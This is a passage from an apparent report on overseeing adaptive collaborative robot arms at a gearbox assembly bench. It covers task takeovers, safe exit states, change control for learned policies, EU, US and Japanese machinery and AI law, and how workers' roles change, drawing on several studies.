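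A sensible compromise is to let the arm reduce its role without asking but require the worker's consent before it takes on more. When it detected overload, the arm could slow down or give way, and it could offer to take over the next housing. A mistaken offer would distract the worker only briefly. But an arm that gives way unexpectedly can surprise someone who was relying on it, and giving way is not always possible in the middle of a task.

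### Taking over a task midway

Most methods for dividing work between people and robots change who does the next task and assume that the current one will finish. Brenter (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Human-to-Robot Communication Channels on Human-Robot Task Takeovers*, a master's thesis at TU Wien, looked at what happens when a person takes over partway through a task. The person needs a way to tell the robot about the takeover, and the robot needs a model of the task that lets it recover. For example, if a worker takes over after a robot arm has tightened three of six bolts, the software has to record which three are tight, or the arm may later skip a bolt or tighten one twice.

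Brenter tested three ways of communicating a takeover. Twenty people built small Lego designs, collecting four bricks themselves while a robot arm fetched the fifth. At certain points, a cue told them to switch colour and take the fifth brick themselves. They interrupted the robot by clicking a button on a screen, by touching the arm, or by simply reaching for the brick, which a camera detected. They rated each method on scales of up to ten:

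| Way to interrupt | Fluency | Liking | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for the brick | 8.0 | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| Touching the arm | 6.9 | 5.7 | 7.9 |
| Clicking a button | 6.6 | 4.1 | 8.0 |

Eighteen of the 20 participants preferred reaching. The differences in fluency and liking were statistically significant overall, but the difference in trust was not. Brenter had expected people to trust the robot more when they gave it an explicit signal, but the results do not support that. Several participants felt that touching the arm was rude or might break it, and some hesitated to take the brick afterwards.

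The experiment made the button harder to use than it would be in a factory. In the pilot sessions, people could interrupt the robot by pressing the space bar, which they did immediately and with little effort. Brenter then replaced the key with an on-screen button that people had to click with a mouse, and programmed the cursor to jump away from it at random. The results therefore show that people prefer reaching to using an awkward button, but not that reaching is better than a large physical button beside the worker's hand.

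Reaching also has a weakness that the ratings don't reflect. During the pilots, the camera sometimes mistook a partly hidden human arm for the robot and interrupted the work when nobody had asked. Brenter moved the camera to reduce this. In the main study, a few people found the method a little frightening because they seemed about to collide with the robot, while others tried to fool it by moving at the last moment. Reaching may work well as a request for the robot arm to give way, since a false detection then only delays the work, but it would be a poor way to give the arm more control.

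### When stopping is not safe

Interrupting a robot may leave it in a dangerous position. If an arm stops while holding a heavy housing above the bench, the load hangs over the worker's hands. If the arm then loses power and its gripper opens, the load falls. If an arm stops while pressing a hand against the fixture, the hand may stay trapped. Stopping halfway through pressing in a bearing may hurt nobody but leave a faulty gearbox that looks finished.

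Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, therefore recommends that companies define approved exit states, meaning the conditions in which a robot may end an interrupted action. For the gearbox arm, they might look like this:

| What the arm is doing | Possible exit | Why an immediate halt may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Moving with an empty gripper | Stop and stay still | It usually is enough |
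| Carrying a housing | Stop with the grip and brakes holding, then lower the housing to a marked place when people are clear | The load stays overhead |
| Pressing in a bearing | Release the force and mark the gearbox as unfinished | The next step may hide a faulty fit |
| Trapping a hand | Remove the force and let the person push the arm away | The brakes may keep the hand trapped |

An engineer has to check each exit against the real hazards. Lowering the housing would be wrong if someone's arm were underneath, so even a safe exit may need a sensor, a decision and a person to approve the last step. The emergency stop must still work at every moment. The exit plan determines which parts keep their power or grip when someone presses the stop, and how the worker then moves the robot arm out of the way.

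Some of this may already exist. Gill-Lakhowal mentions PackML, a standard set of operating states for packaging machines; ISA-88, a standard for controlling batch processes; and fail positions, which devices such as valves take when they lose power. He advises companies to verify that these cover the robot's actions. A state called "stopped" gives an operator little information about whether the gripper is holding a bolt or a 15-kilogram housing.

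Gill-Lakhowal also separates the withdrawal of authority from faults and hazards. Suppose an engineer withdraws approval for a new software version while the arm is carrying a cover. The arm works properly and nobody is in danger, but it no longer has permission to continue. Stopping immediately could create a problem, and finishing the whole gearbox would ignore the engineer's decision, so putting the cover down and waiting would probably be best.

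To test the plan, Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing authority at random moments and comparing the robot's response with the approved exit. Random tests alone can miss a short phase in which the arm has no safe exit. If that phase lasts 1.2 seconds of a 60-second cycle, each test has a 2% chance of landing in it. Engineers would need 149 tests for a 95% chance of finding it, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. They should therefore also interrupt the arm as it picks up, presses or releases something.

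### Keeping control of updates

A worker can refuse a cover but cannot refuse a change in the arm's behaviour without being told about it. Overseeing learned behaviour means applying ordinary change control to a system whose rules are hard to read. At a minimum, this requires a version record that links each learned policy to its training data, the camera software, the permitted tools and loads, the safety settings, the test results and the person who approved it. The record should also include the settings that the arm learns for individual workers, because two arms with the same version number may otherwise behave differently.

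If the arm learns continuously, the record becomes hard to interpret because there is no fixed version to test. The software could instead collect data during the week, and engineers could test a proposed update before releasing it. They could first run the new policy without letting it control the arm and compare its choices with the current policy's. This would expose some strange decisions, but it wouldn't show how people and the new policy adapt to each other, because the worker would still be responding to the old policy. To see that, engineers need a supervised trial at one station.

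Not every change needs the same test:

| Trigger | What may no longer hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New learned policy | Usual paths, task choices and the worker's expectations | Recorded jobs, exit states and a supervised trial |
| New tool or heavier part | Contact forces and stopping distances | The worst permitted posture, speed and load |
| Moved camera or bench | Sensor coverage and estimates of intention | Detection, including partly hidden hands |
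| More wrong guesses without a known change | The match between the policy and the current work | Likely causes first, then the original acceptance tests |

The last trigger depends on logs, because people can easily miss a gradual decline. Suppose the arm makes one guess per gearbox and 480 guesses per shift, and its error rate rises from 5% to 8%. The worker would see about 38 wrong guesses per shift instead of 24, and a busy worker might not notice the difference or might blame a bad day. A standard statistical comparison of about 1,050 guesses from before the change with 1,050 from after it, a little over two shifts each, would have about an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

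A useful log records what the arm estimated, which action it chose, its mode, its speed and load, the active safety limits, and any refusal or takeover by the worker. It also needs the same clock as the mobile robot and the scheduling software, or nobody can reconstruct a chain of events such as the late delivery. For interruptions, Gill-Lakhowal also asks how quickly the withdrawal reached the motors, who approved the exit, and what authority the robot had throughout the action. Detailed logs also record the worker's behaviour, and people who expect a manager to count their refusals may stop refusing, so the company has to decide who may read the logs.

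Rolling back to an earlier version of a robot's policy limits the damage from a bad update only if that version still fits the station. A policy that engineers approved for one gripper may be unsafe after the gripper is replaced. Engineers should restore the matching safety settings along with the policy, and do so while the arm is at rest. They should also tell the workers, because someone who has spent two weeks getting used to the new behaviour can be surprised by the old one.

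After an injury or a near miss, the first step is to preserve the software version and logs before the system learns from the event or overwrites them. Reviewers should then establish what the worker could see at the time and whether there was enough time to act. Finding that the operator failed to intervene explains very little if the warning lasted half a second. Reviewers should also examine refusals, because a cluster around one task may reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt. A fall in refusals is harder to interpret, since the arm may have improved or people may have stopped checking it.

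If each review adds another restriction on what the arm may choose, the station may end up with an expensive robot that repeats a nearly fixed sequence. Whoever decides whether to keep it should then compare it with a simpler, fixed-sequence arm, counting the time that workers and engineers spend overseeing each one.

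## What oversight does the law require?

A company cannot drop all oversight of an adaptive arm, even though the oversight may cost more than the arm saves. In the European Union, some of that oversight becomes a legal duty on 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive. That regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), sets health and safety requirements that manufacturers must meet before a machine is sold or first used. Employers have separate duties, mostly under national law, once people work with the machine. Technical standards such as ISO 10218 are voluntary in themselves, but following one is often the easiest way to show that a machine meets a binding requirement.

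### Requirements for machines that change

Several requirements apply only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. The regulation's definitions do not include this phrase. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) describes machines that do defined tasks in structured environments but can learn new actions and become more autonomous. An arm that keeps learning at the bench clearly fits that description, but one whose learned policy stopped changing before installation may not, even if its next action is just as hard to foresee.

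The last two requirements in this table apply to all machines, and the others to self-evolving ones:

| Requirement | What it could mean at the gearbox station |
|---|---|
| Where relevant, communicate planned actions to operators, including what the machine will do and why | The arm shows that it is about to bring the cover because it has inferred that the gears are in |
| Take no action beyond the defined task and movement space | The policy can choose between bearings, covers and bolts, but cannot reach past the bench or take on a new kind of job |
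| Allow people to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe | An engineer can restrict or replace a policy that has started to behave dangerously |
| Record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and keep it for a year | The log shows why the separation monitor did or did not stop the arm |
| Prevent the machine or its operators from changing settings or rules in hazardous ways, including while it learns | The arm cannot teach itself to use a shorter separation distance |
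| Keep a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years after each upload | An inspector can find out which version was running on a given day |

The duty to communicate planned actions comes closest to protecting predictability to the worker. But it appears in a list of ergonomic principles for reducing fatigue and stress, and it sets no minimum warning time. A display that announced the cover half a second before the arm moved might satisfy the wording and still leave the worker no time to object. The duty to explain "why" could be hard to meet with a policy that turns camera images directly into movement, because such a policy may produce no estimate or plan to report.

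The same list includes avoiding a work rate set by the machine and monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. The law therefore discourages designs that depend on a worker watching the arm all day. Most machines must also have an emergency stop that works in every mode. The stop is only a backup to other safeguards, so a manufacturer cannot use it to justify leaving out separation monitoring.

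The rule on correction concerns keeping the machine safe, so it gives a worker no general right to overrule a harmless but annoying choice of task. The European Union requires the records only so that manufacturers can show that they comply when a national authority asks. A log of the arm's wrong guesses and the worker's refusals goes beyond this requirement.

Another rule affects robots that change mode by themselves. A machine whose modes need different protective measures must have a selector that people can lock in each position, or another method that restricts certain functions to certain categories of operator. A robot arm that switches mode when it predicts that the worker wants to guide it by hand is hard to reconcile with this rule, unless the same protective measures cover both modes.

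The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards from any intended evolution of the machine's behaviour that is foreseeable at the time of sale. It must also cover interactions between machines that work as an integral whole. If the arm and the mobile robot at the gearbox station form such a system, the manufacturer must consider chains of events like the late delivery. But the regulation defines risk in terms of injury and damage to health, so the assessment would not cover a chain that only delayed the gearboxes.

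### Who is responsible for changes

A company that builds a machine for its own use counts as a manufacturer. A robot arm sold without a specific application is usually "partly completed machinery", so a factory that buys one and adds the gripper, scanner and task program itself will often have a manufacturer's duties as well as an employer's.

If the manufacturer planned a software update when it sold the machine, the original risk assessment should already cover it. An unplanned change requires a new conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that a machine meets the requirements, only if it is a "substantial modification". This means that the change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and that it requires either guards or protective devices that involve modifying the existing safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. Whoever makes the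 change is responsible for the new assessment.

If an unplanned update made the arm carry housings over the worker's side of the bench, and the station then needed another scanner connected to its safety controls, the update would probably be a substantial modification. An update that only lowered the threshold for inferring that the gears are in place would probably not be one, although it might make the arm much harder for the worker to predict. Most of the change control needed for such an update therefore depends on the company's judgement and its duties as an employer.

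### When an outside body has to check

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but the European Parliament's official summary, *Regulation on machinery products*, confirms that third-party assessment is compulsory for everything in Part A of the regulation's first annex. This assessment is done by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for the work. Two Part A categories involve machine learning. One covers safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to perform safety functions. The other covers machines with such systems built in, but only those systems need the outside assessment.

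Part B includes devices that detect people and logic units that perform safety functions. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), manufacturers can declare that these products comply if they fully apply harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. Products that meet these European standards are presumed to comply with the law. If the standards don't cover every relevant requirement, manufacturers must involve a notified body.

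Manufacturers have disputed what the machine-learning categories mean. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, four trade associations argued that the meaning was still unsettled, which would affect how companies design safety software. They asked the European Commission to postpone these provisions until at least 24 months after it finished its guidance. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed any postponement, arguing that assessment by a notified body was crucial because AI that performs a safety function is rightly considered high-risk. By March 2026 the associations had dropped their request for a postponement without explaining why. The guidance was still unfinished in April, and the Commission confirmed that it would not be binding.

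### How machinery moved within the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI system in a machine is high-risk if product law requires a third-party assessment and the system is either a safety component or the machine itself. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard its output, and intervene or stop it.

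Machinery originally appeared in Section A of the Act's first annex, so these duties would have applied directly alongside machinery law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. It works in four steps:

1. It deletes machinery from Section A and adds the Machinery Regulation to Section B.
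2. For high-risk AI in Section B products, it leaves only a few provisions of the AI Act in force, mainly the rule that classifies a system as high-risk, a rule on testing in real conditions, and some closing provisions. Article 14 is not among them.
3. It requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are laws the Commission makes under powers that the Parliament and Council have given it. These must reflect Article 14 and the other technical requirements in the same part of the AI Act, as well as the duties on quality management, log-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.
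4. It states that the delegated acts "shall apply by 2 August 2028".

The last step sets a deadline for the Commission but does not guarantee that the rules will be ready. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, the Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within two months, and either can extend that period by another two months.

### Human oversight in the meantime

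Until the delegated acts apply, manufacturers of robots with high-risk safety components have no direct duty under Article 14. This is partly because machinery moved from Section A to Section B. The European Union also postponed the high-risk duties for AI in all regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028, so Article 14 would not have applied to these robots before then even if machinery had stayed in Section A.

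Under Section A, the duty would have started automatically on 2 August 2028. Under Section B, it starts only when the Commission adopts a delegated act bringing it into machinery law, so a late act would delay the duty. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation's own rules on stopping, correction, planned actions and records will partly overlap with the duty, but they do not require manufacturers to help people notice when they are relying on the robot too much. This omission is significant because participants in Legler and Bullinger's experiment disregarded failures.

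A more lasting change affects employers. Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Employers must also inform the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Article 26 is not on the list of provisions that the delegated acts must reflect, which is understandable because the Machinery Regulation covers products, not how employers use them. The delegated acts could therefore reflect every provision on the list without restoring these duties for AI in machinery.

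### The dispute over the exemption

The argument for the change is that manufacturers should not have to satisfy two overlapping laws for the same machine. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives the example of a vision system that detects people. In principle, its manufacturer will no longer need separate conformity assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. The European Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Its summary of the vote, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), describes the aim as removing overlapping requirements while ensuring an equivalent level of health and safety.

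The claim about duplicate assessments is overstated. For products in Section A, Article 43 of the AI Act already makes the AI requirements part of the assessment under the product's own law. Manufacturers would still have had to follow two sets of legal requirements and standards, and notified bodies would have needed approval for both. This would have been a burden, especially since about 98% of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized, but a smaller one than two complete assessments.

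The trade union federation industriAll Europe objects that the change could let some high-impact applications escape strict oversight and leave workers with weaker, more fragmented protection. Its description of the change as removing machinery from automatic classification as high-risk is not quite accurate, because the classification rule still applies but no longer triggers the AI Act's main duties. The concern about fragmentation is better founded, because manufacturers' duties will be in machinery law, while the parallel duties for employers may have no replacement.

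The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, and not only for machinery. AI used only for purposes such as performance optimisation, automation or convenience, with no safety role, no longer qualifies unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The exception matters for robots because software that chooses tasks for efficiency can still be dangerous if nothing else limits what the arm does.

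If the Commission carries over Article 14 faithfully and on time, manufacturers' duties in August 2028 should be much the same as without the move. EUROGIP also says the result will depend on what the delegated acts contain. I give the unions' objection more weight on employers' duties, because the Omnibus itself leaves that gap even if the Commission does its work well.

### Two versions of the gearbox robot

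Suppose one version of the gearbox arm uses a learned policy only to choose the order of its tasks. A conventional scanner and safety controller limit its speed and keep it a minimum distance from people. A second version follows a fixed sequence, but a learned component detects people in camera images and signals the safety controller to stop the arm.

| Question | Learned task order | Learned detection of people |
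|---|---|---|
| Is the learned part a safety component? | Probably not, if the separate limits keep every possible choice safe | Yes |
| Does it need a notified body? | Not because of the policy, although the scanner falls under Part B | Yes if it is self-evolving, and probably for now even if it is not |
| Must the arm communicate its planned actions? | Yes, where relevant, if the policy counts as self-evolving | The same test applies, although a fixed sequence leaves less to explain |
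| When would an Article 14 duty apply? | Possibly from 2 December 2027, through the AI Act's rules on employment | Once the delegated acts apply, due by 2 August 2028 |

The first answer for the task-order version depends on how complete the separate limits are. If the policy can choose to hand over a blade and the only limits are on speed and force, a failure of the policy could endanger the worker, and it might then count as a safety component after all.

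The task-order version could also come under the AI Act through its rules on employment. The Act classifies certain systems used in employment as high-risk, including those intended to allocate tasks according to a person's behaviour or personal traits. Software that reorders jobs because the shafts are late would probably fall outside this category, but software that gives the heavy housing to the arm because the worker is slow or tired might fall within it. The exemption for machinery covers only systems that are high-risk because of product law, so both Article 14 and the employer's duties under Article 26 would apply to a system in the employment category. The arm without a learned safety function could then face a human-oversight duty eight months before the arm with one. Regulators and courts have not yet settled how far the employment category applies to robot task planning.

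If engineers froze the detection version's learned component before sale, the manufacturer could argue that it isn't self-evolving and belongs in Part B with ordinary detection devices. But self-declaration under Part B requires harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, and EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that machinery standards addressing AI were not yet available, so the manufacturer would probably need a notified body anyway.

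Compliance would be harder for a detector that kept learning during shifts. The manufacturer would have to show that no change the detector made to its own rules could lead to a hazardous situation, such as failing to recognise a worker in a new uniform. Freezing each version and assessing the next one before release would be much simpler.

### Employers' duties in Europe, the United States and Japan

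The European Union lets member states set rules to protect people who install or use machinery, as long as those rules do not permit modifications that conflict with the regulation. Each country also writes into national law the minimum duties that separate EU directives set for employers. The Framework Directive of 1989 requires employers to assess risks, train workers and consult them or their representatives when planning new technology. A factory therefore has to consult its workers or their representatives about an adaptive arm whether or not the AI Act applies.

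The same directive protects workers from being disadvantaged for taking appropriate action against serious and imminent danger, unless they act carelessly or negligently. This should protect someone who stops the arm to save a colleague's hand, but it does not clearly protect someone who stops it because it keeps fetching the wrong cover. The company's own rules may have to protect workers in the second case.

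In the United States, federal workplace law places most binding duties on employers. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires them to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Employers must also follow general rules on guarding machines and isolating their energy supply during servicing. OSHA, the federal safety agency, has long had no robot-specific standard, and manufacturers do not need general federal approval before selling industrial robots. ANSI/A3 R15.06 is voluntary, but inspectors can use such a standard as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard and knows how to reduce it. Manufacturers may also be liable for a defective robot, though usually only after it has injured someone.

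Japan also relies mainly on employers, but it has rules specifically for industrial robots. Its safety ordinance requires a fence, an enclosure or other necessary measures where a moving robot could endanger a worker. A 2013 labour ministry notice clarified that employers can do without a fence if a risk assessment shows that contact would not endanger workers, or if the robot and its installation meet the ISO standards. People who teach or inspect robots within a robot's range of movement need special training. Robots whose motors are all rated at 80 watts or less fall outside these rules. Manufacturers only have to try to prevent accidents through how they design and build machines.

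| Jurisdiction | Binding on manufacturers | Binding on employers | Role of voluntary standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Design requirements, with outside assessment for some products | Risk assessment, training and consultation under national law | Harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity |
| United States | Mainly liability for defective products | Protection from recognised hazards, machine guarding and safe servicing | Evidence of known hazards and feasible precautions |
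| Japan | A general duty to endeavour to prevent accidents | Fences or other measures, and special training for some tasks | ISO standards can justify working without a fence |

The general workplace rules in the United States and Japan have no equivalent of the EU's requirement that a self-evolving machine communicate what it is going to do and why. An employer in either country could still insist on a robot arm that announces its next action, and a risk assessment might give the employer good reason to.

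## What work do people do in a team with an adaptive robot?

An arm that announces its next action helps only if someone at the bench has the job of responding and the time to do it. Such duties are easy to overlook when a company decides which tasks people do and which machines do, a decision called function allocation. A typical plan for the gearbox station would assign the tasks of fitting the shafts and driving the bolts, but not the task of checking whether the arm has guessed correctly.

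### Dividing tasks by who does them better

The best-known tool for function allocation is the Fitts list, named after the psychologist Paul Fitts, who edited a 1951 report on air-traffic control. It lists what people do better than machines and what machines do better. *Zooming in on the Impact of Collaborative Robot Arms in Manufacturing Workplaces* (Wolffgramm, Corporaal and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to cobots. People are good at recognising patterns, coping with the unexpected and setting goals, but poor at repetition, high precision and staying alert. Cobots have roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. At the gearbox station, the arm would therefore press in the bearings and the person would mesh the gears.

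The Fitts list gives each task to either the person or the machine, and levels of automation describe the cases in between. The ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978 runs from the lowest level, where the person decides everything, to the highest, where the computer acts without consulting anyone. At the middle levels, the computer suggests an action, carries it out once the person approves, or goes ahead unless the person objects in time. The gearbox arm could bring the cover in any of these ways. An adaptive arm might use several of them in one shift, so no single level describes it.

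Critics object that both tools rely on what they call the substitution myth, the assumption that a company can hand a task to a machine while everything else stays the same. Once the arm fits the covers, the worker has to keep both hands clear, notice a crooked cover, refill the stack and restart the arm after a stop. The worker also loses the last look at the gears that came with fitting the cover by hand.

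Wolffgramm and colleagues studied 15 small Dutch manufacturers. In every firm, the cobot took over many of the operator's tasks, and the operator gained others, such as positioning parts, restocking, troubleshooting and cleaning. Fifteen of the 20 operators interviewed said they programmed the cobot themselves.

The older tools are still useful early in design, when there is no workplace to observe. Wolffgramm and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by De Winter that reaffirms the Fitts list. Designers can use the list to rule out bad ideas quickly, such as having a person place hundreds of identical bearings a day, and the levels to describe how much authority the arm should have. The result is only a first draft, and a designer then has to trace what each transfer adds to the remaining work, as Johnson and colleagues do in their colour-coded analysis.

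A list of strengths can miss why a firm uses a cobot. In nine of the 15 firms in the Dutch study, the cobot did some part of the job no better than the operator, or more slowly. These included all four firms that used it to load machines, a task that seems ideal for a robot. They accepted the slower loading because it freed the operator to work elsewhere.

### Seven roles at one station

The gearbox station needs people in at least seven roles. One person may hold several of them, and each changes when the arm begins to adapt:

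| Role | Decisions | Knowledge | Authority | What changes when the arm adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-worker | When a step is finished and whether the gears are good | The assembly and the arm's usual responses | To refuse or delay a handover | Has to judge whether the arm has guessed correctly |
| Teacher | Which examples the arm should learn from | Good technique, and which habits are only shortcuts | To withhold or delete a bad example | Ordinary work may become training data |
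| Supervisor | Whether the arm's choice of task suits the station | The production plan and the arm's limits | To pause the arm and reorder jobs | Has to check the arm's choices as well as its output |
| Exception handler | Whether to retry, finish by hand or scrap the part | How to build a gearbox without the arm | To stop the station for as long as it takes | Sees fewer routine failures and more unfamiliar ones |
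| Maintainer | When to clean, recalibrate or replace something | Mechanics, sensors and software versions | To take the arm out of service | A dirty lens may cause wrong guesses without triggering an alarm |
| Integrator | Which tools, tasks and data the arm may use | The whole application | To leave out an unsuitable task | Defines a set of permitted choices instead of a sequence |
| Safety assessor | Whether the limits cover every permitted choice | Hazards, standards and measured stopping performance | To withhold approval | Has to find the worst permitted combination, and review it after updates |

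The teacher's role changes most. A worker who programs a fixed arm knows when the teaching starts and stops. An arm that learns from daily work may also learn from an afternoon when the worker was in a hurry and skipped a check. The worker then needs a way to mark that afternoon as a bad example without fear of being punished for the skipped check.

Workers get less practice at handling failures as the arm improves. If the arm fails on 5% of 480 gearboxes per shift, the worker deals with 24 failures and stays in practice. At 0.5%, there are 2.4 failures per shift, so three workers who rotate through the station would each average less than one, and the failures that remain are likely to be the most unusual.

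Large companies can give these roles to different people. In a small firm, the operator may be co-worker, teacher, supervisor, exception handler and maintainer within the same hour. The safety assessor's role is the one to keep separate, because someone who has promised to have the arm running by a deadline is under pressure to approve it.

### What European companies report

*Advanced robotic automation* (Heinold, Rosen and Wischniewski, 2023) compiles 11 case studies at nine companies for EU-OSHA. The studies draw on a written questionnaire, followed by interviews of 60 to 90 minutes aimed at managers, safety and technical engineers, data protection officers, and workers or works council members. Three cases involve only software. The others include a robot arm that holds parts during assembly, an automated excavator and a robotic sawmill.

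Automation changed the content of the job little or not at all in six of the 11 cases, and moderately in three. It changed the job significantly in the robotic inspection of gas vessels and completely in the sawmill, which was a new site. Large changes in routine often came from a wider reorganisation. At a Portuguese car-parts factory, workers used to stay at one station for eight hours. After a cobot took over sewing bags, the company had them change stations every two hours.

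Cobots can considerably reduce the physical strain on workers. At a Slovenian factory, a cobot lifts parts weighing 2.5 to 3.5 kilograms 600 to 700 times a day, or roughly 1.5 to 2.5 tonnes. The worker who used to lift them now spends more time inspecting them. All the companies that had set out to improve ergonomics said they had succeeded.

Some of the other expected benefits are not yet confirmed. Most of the systems were less than five years old, so the companies could not yet tell whether the systems prevented long-term strain injuries. Most companies also wanted to move people into more creative or demanding work, but this was still under way because workers needed training first. Meanwhile, the most common new tasks were operating and maintaining the machine, checking its output and doing minor secondary jobs.

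These accounts come from companies that considered their projects successful, and several of the companies develop such technology themselves. None of the AI systems learned continuously during work, so the cases also provide little evidence about robots that learn on the job.

### What changed in 15 small Dutch firms

Wolffgramm and colleagues' study is more useful on the costs. They interviewed 16 managers and 20 operators at firms where a cobot had been in production for between six months and six years. The cobots welded, loaded machines, inspected, packed, drilled, greased or assembled. The interviewees compared the station with how it had worked before the cobot. Seventeen operators also sorted cards that named features of a motivating job:

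| Feature of the job | Increased | Unchanged | Decreased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialisation | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Problem-solving | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Complexity | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Variety of tasks | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| Freedom to schedule own work | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Feedback from the job itself | 2 | 15 | 0 |

For 13 of the 17, some features had increased and none had decreased. Problem-solving increased partly because the cobot caused more technical problems than manual work had, so not everyone would consider that increase an improvement.

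Operators usually left the station to do something else once the cobot had handled the first few parts correctly. In nine firms, they became less aware of what was happening there, and in eight they trusted the cobot without mentioning its limits. Only three firms had neither problem. Operators in seven firms inspected fewer products than before, and in five they noticed too late that the cobot had stopped.

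Productivity rose in five firms, including one where welding became three times as fast, but two of the five also had stoppages that reduced productivity. In five other firms, the station took longer per product than before, and some of these firms ran the cobot after hours to catch up.

The sample was small and included only firms that agreed to take part, and the comparisons rely on memory. The cobots also ran fixed programs, mostly on large batches of the same few products. An adaptive arm that needed the worker's hands at every gearbox would keep the worker at the bench, which might prevent some of this loss of awareness, but an arm that adapted well enough to run unattended would probably make the loss worse.

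### A less favourable survey, and robots with names

In the 2022 survey of workers that Riso and Adascalitei used, however, working with robots was associated with more intense work, more surveillance, less autonomy and a worse social environment. From their case studies, Riso and Adascalitei attribute such outcomes to organisation and management choices rather than the technology itself.

The Dutch firms support this in one respect, because they used similar arms for opposite purposes. Three firms gave repetitive tasks to the cobot and more complex ones to their operators. Three others used it to create simpler jobs that a wider range of people could do. But the technology also affects which choices managers have. For example, a manager can easily monitor a worker's pace through an arm that times every movement of the worker's hands, but not through one that records nothing.

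The survey cannot establish causation, because companies may install robots where work is already fast and closely monitored. It also included only about 800 people who worked with interactive robots, spread across many kinds of job.

The evidence on social life also conflicts. None of the companies in the EU-OSHA cases reported that the technology had isolated anyone, and some said that workers had more time to help each other. At one German factory with more than 100 robots, workers had named about half of them, and some treated the robots as colleagues. The company saw this as a sign of acceptance, which it may be, but people also name boats and cars, and naming a robot does not show that a worker trusts it to the right degree.

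One possible reason for the conflict is that the companies mostly put cobots at stations where somebody already worked alone. If a robot arm replaced the second person at the gearbox bench, the remaining worker would lose someone to talk to.

### Who should lead?

People will accept a robot as scheduler, at least for a short time. *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay et al., 2015) reports experiments in which a robot allocated tasks better than people did, and people preferred to give it that authority. When people allocated the work themselves, they were more likely to take on a disproportionate share if their teammates included a robot.

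That is a good reason to let software propose the order of jobs, but weaker evidence for letting it decide everything, because a participant who gives up control for an afternoon doesn't have to work under the schedule for years. Participants in Natarajan and colleagues' simulation also mostly disliked a robot that took control without explaining why.

The EU-OSHA cases contain no reports of workers feeling a loss of control, even though most of the systems were mandatory and companies had adjusted production lines to the machine's rate. In manufacturing, feeling in control mainly meant being able to start and stop the machine. Heinold and colleagues note that this work was already heavily standardised. Workers may therefore have had little control over their schedule before the machines were introduced.

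Dutch operators who reported more autonomy often said they could choose when or whether to use the cobot. An arm that assigned their next task would remove that choice. At the gearbox station, the software could propose the next model, because it has the delivery times and deadlines. Whoever has to answer for a faulty gearbox needs control over the decisions that could cause it, so the worker should decide whether the gears are good and when the housing is clear, and should be able to refuse a proposal that makes either judgement harder.

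### The price of adapting to fatigue and stress

A robot that adjusts to a worker's fatigue, stress or emotions has to collect data about that worker's body or behaviour. *Collaborative Robots Adapting Their Behavior Based on Workers’ Psychological States* (Morandini, Currò and colleagues, 2025) reviews 23 experiments with such robots. In one, a cobot at a plastic-moulding task redistributed the work and suggested breaks when skin conductance and heart signals indicated stress or fatigue. In another, software read facial expressions during handovers, and the robot changed speed or paused when the person seemed frustrated.

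Twenty-one of the 23 studies found benefits, but the evidence is limited. The studies had 331 participants in total, about 14 each, with an average age of 28. Four lacked a control group, and most tested people in a single session. They give little idea of how older workers would respond, or how anyone would respond late in a shift or after six months. Results were mixed in one study of remotely operated robots, where guiding forces helped stressed operators but restricted their movement.

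Morandini and colleagues warn that workers may find continuous monitoring intrusive, and they raise concerns about privacy and data security. Making the data anonymous would not easily solve the problem, because resting heart rates differ from person to person and the gearbox arm would probably need a record of what is normal for each worker. The arm would use that record to slow down for a tired worker, but a manager could also use it to see which workers tire first.

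The companies in the EU-OSHA cases had an easier task because their AI systems did not need to identify anyone. The excavator's cameras detected people without identifying them, and the system did not store the video. Another company wrote software that removed everything except the grid from its calibration videos, so the worker holding the grid did not appear.

A station that adapts to fatigue could store its readings on the robot arm, delete them at the end of the shift and give managers no access to them. It could also work without the readings if the worker had a button to slow the arm down or have it take the next heavy housing, although a tired worker might be reluctant to press it.

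Monitoring can also change who leads. One mobile robot in the review took more control when the person's attention or confidence seemed low, and gave it back when these recovered. Performance improved in the experiment, but over a longer period a hesitant new worker might get the least practice at the decisions he or she needs to learn.

### Skill, workload and blame

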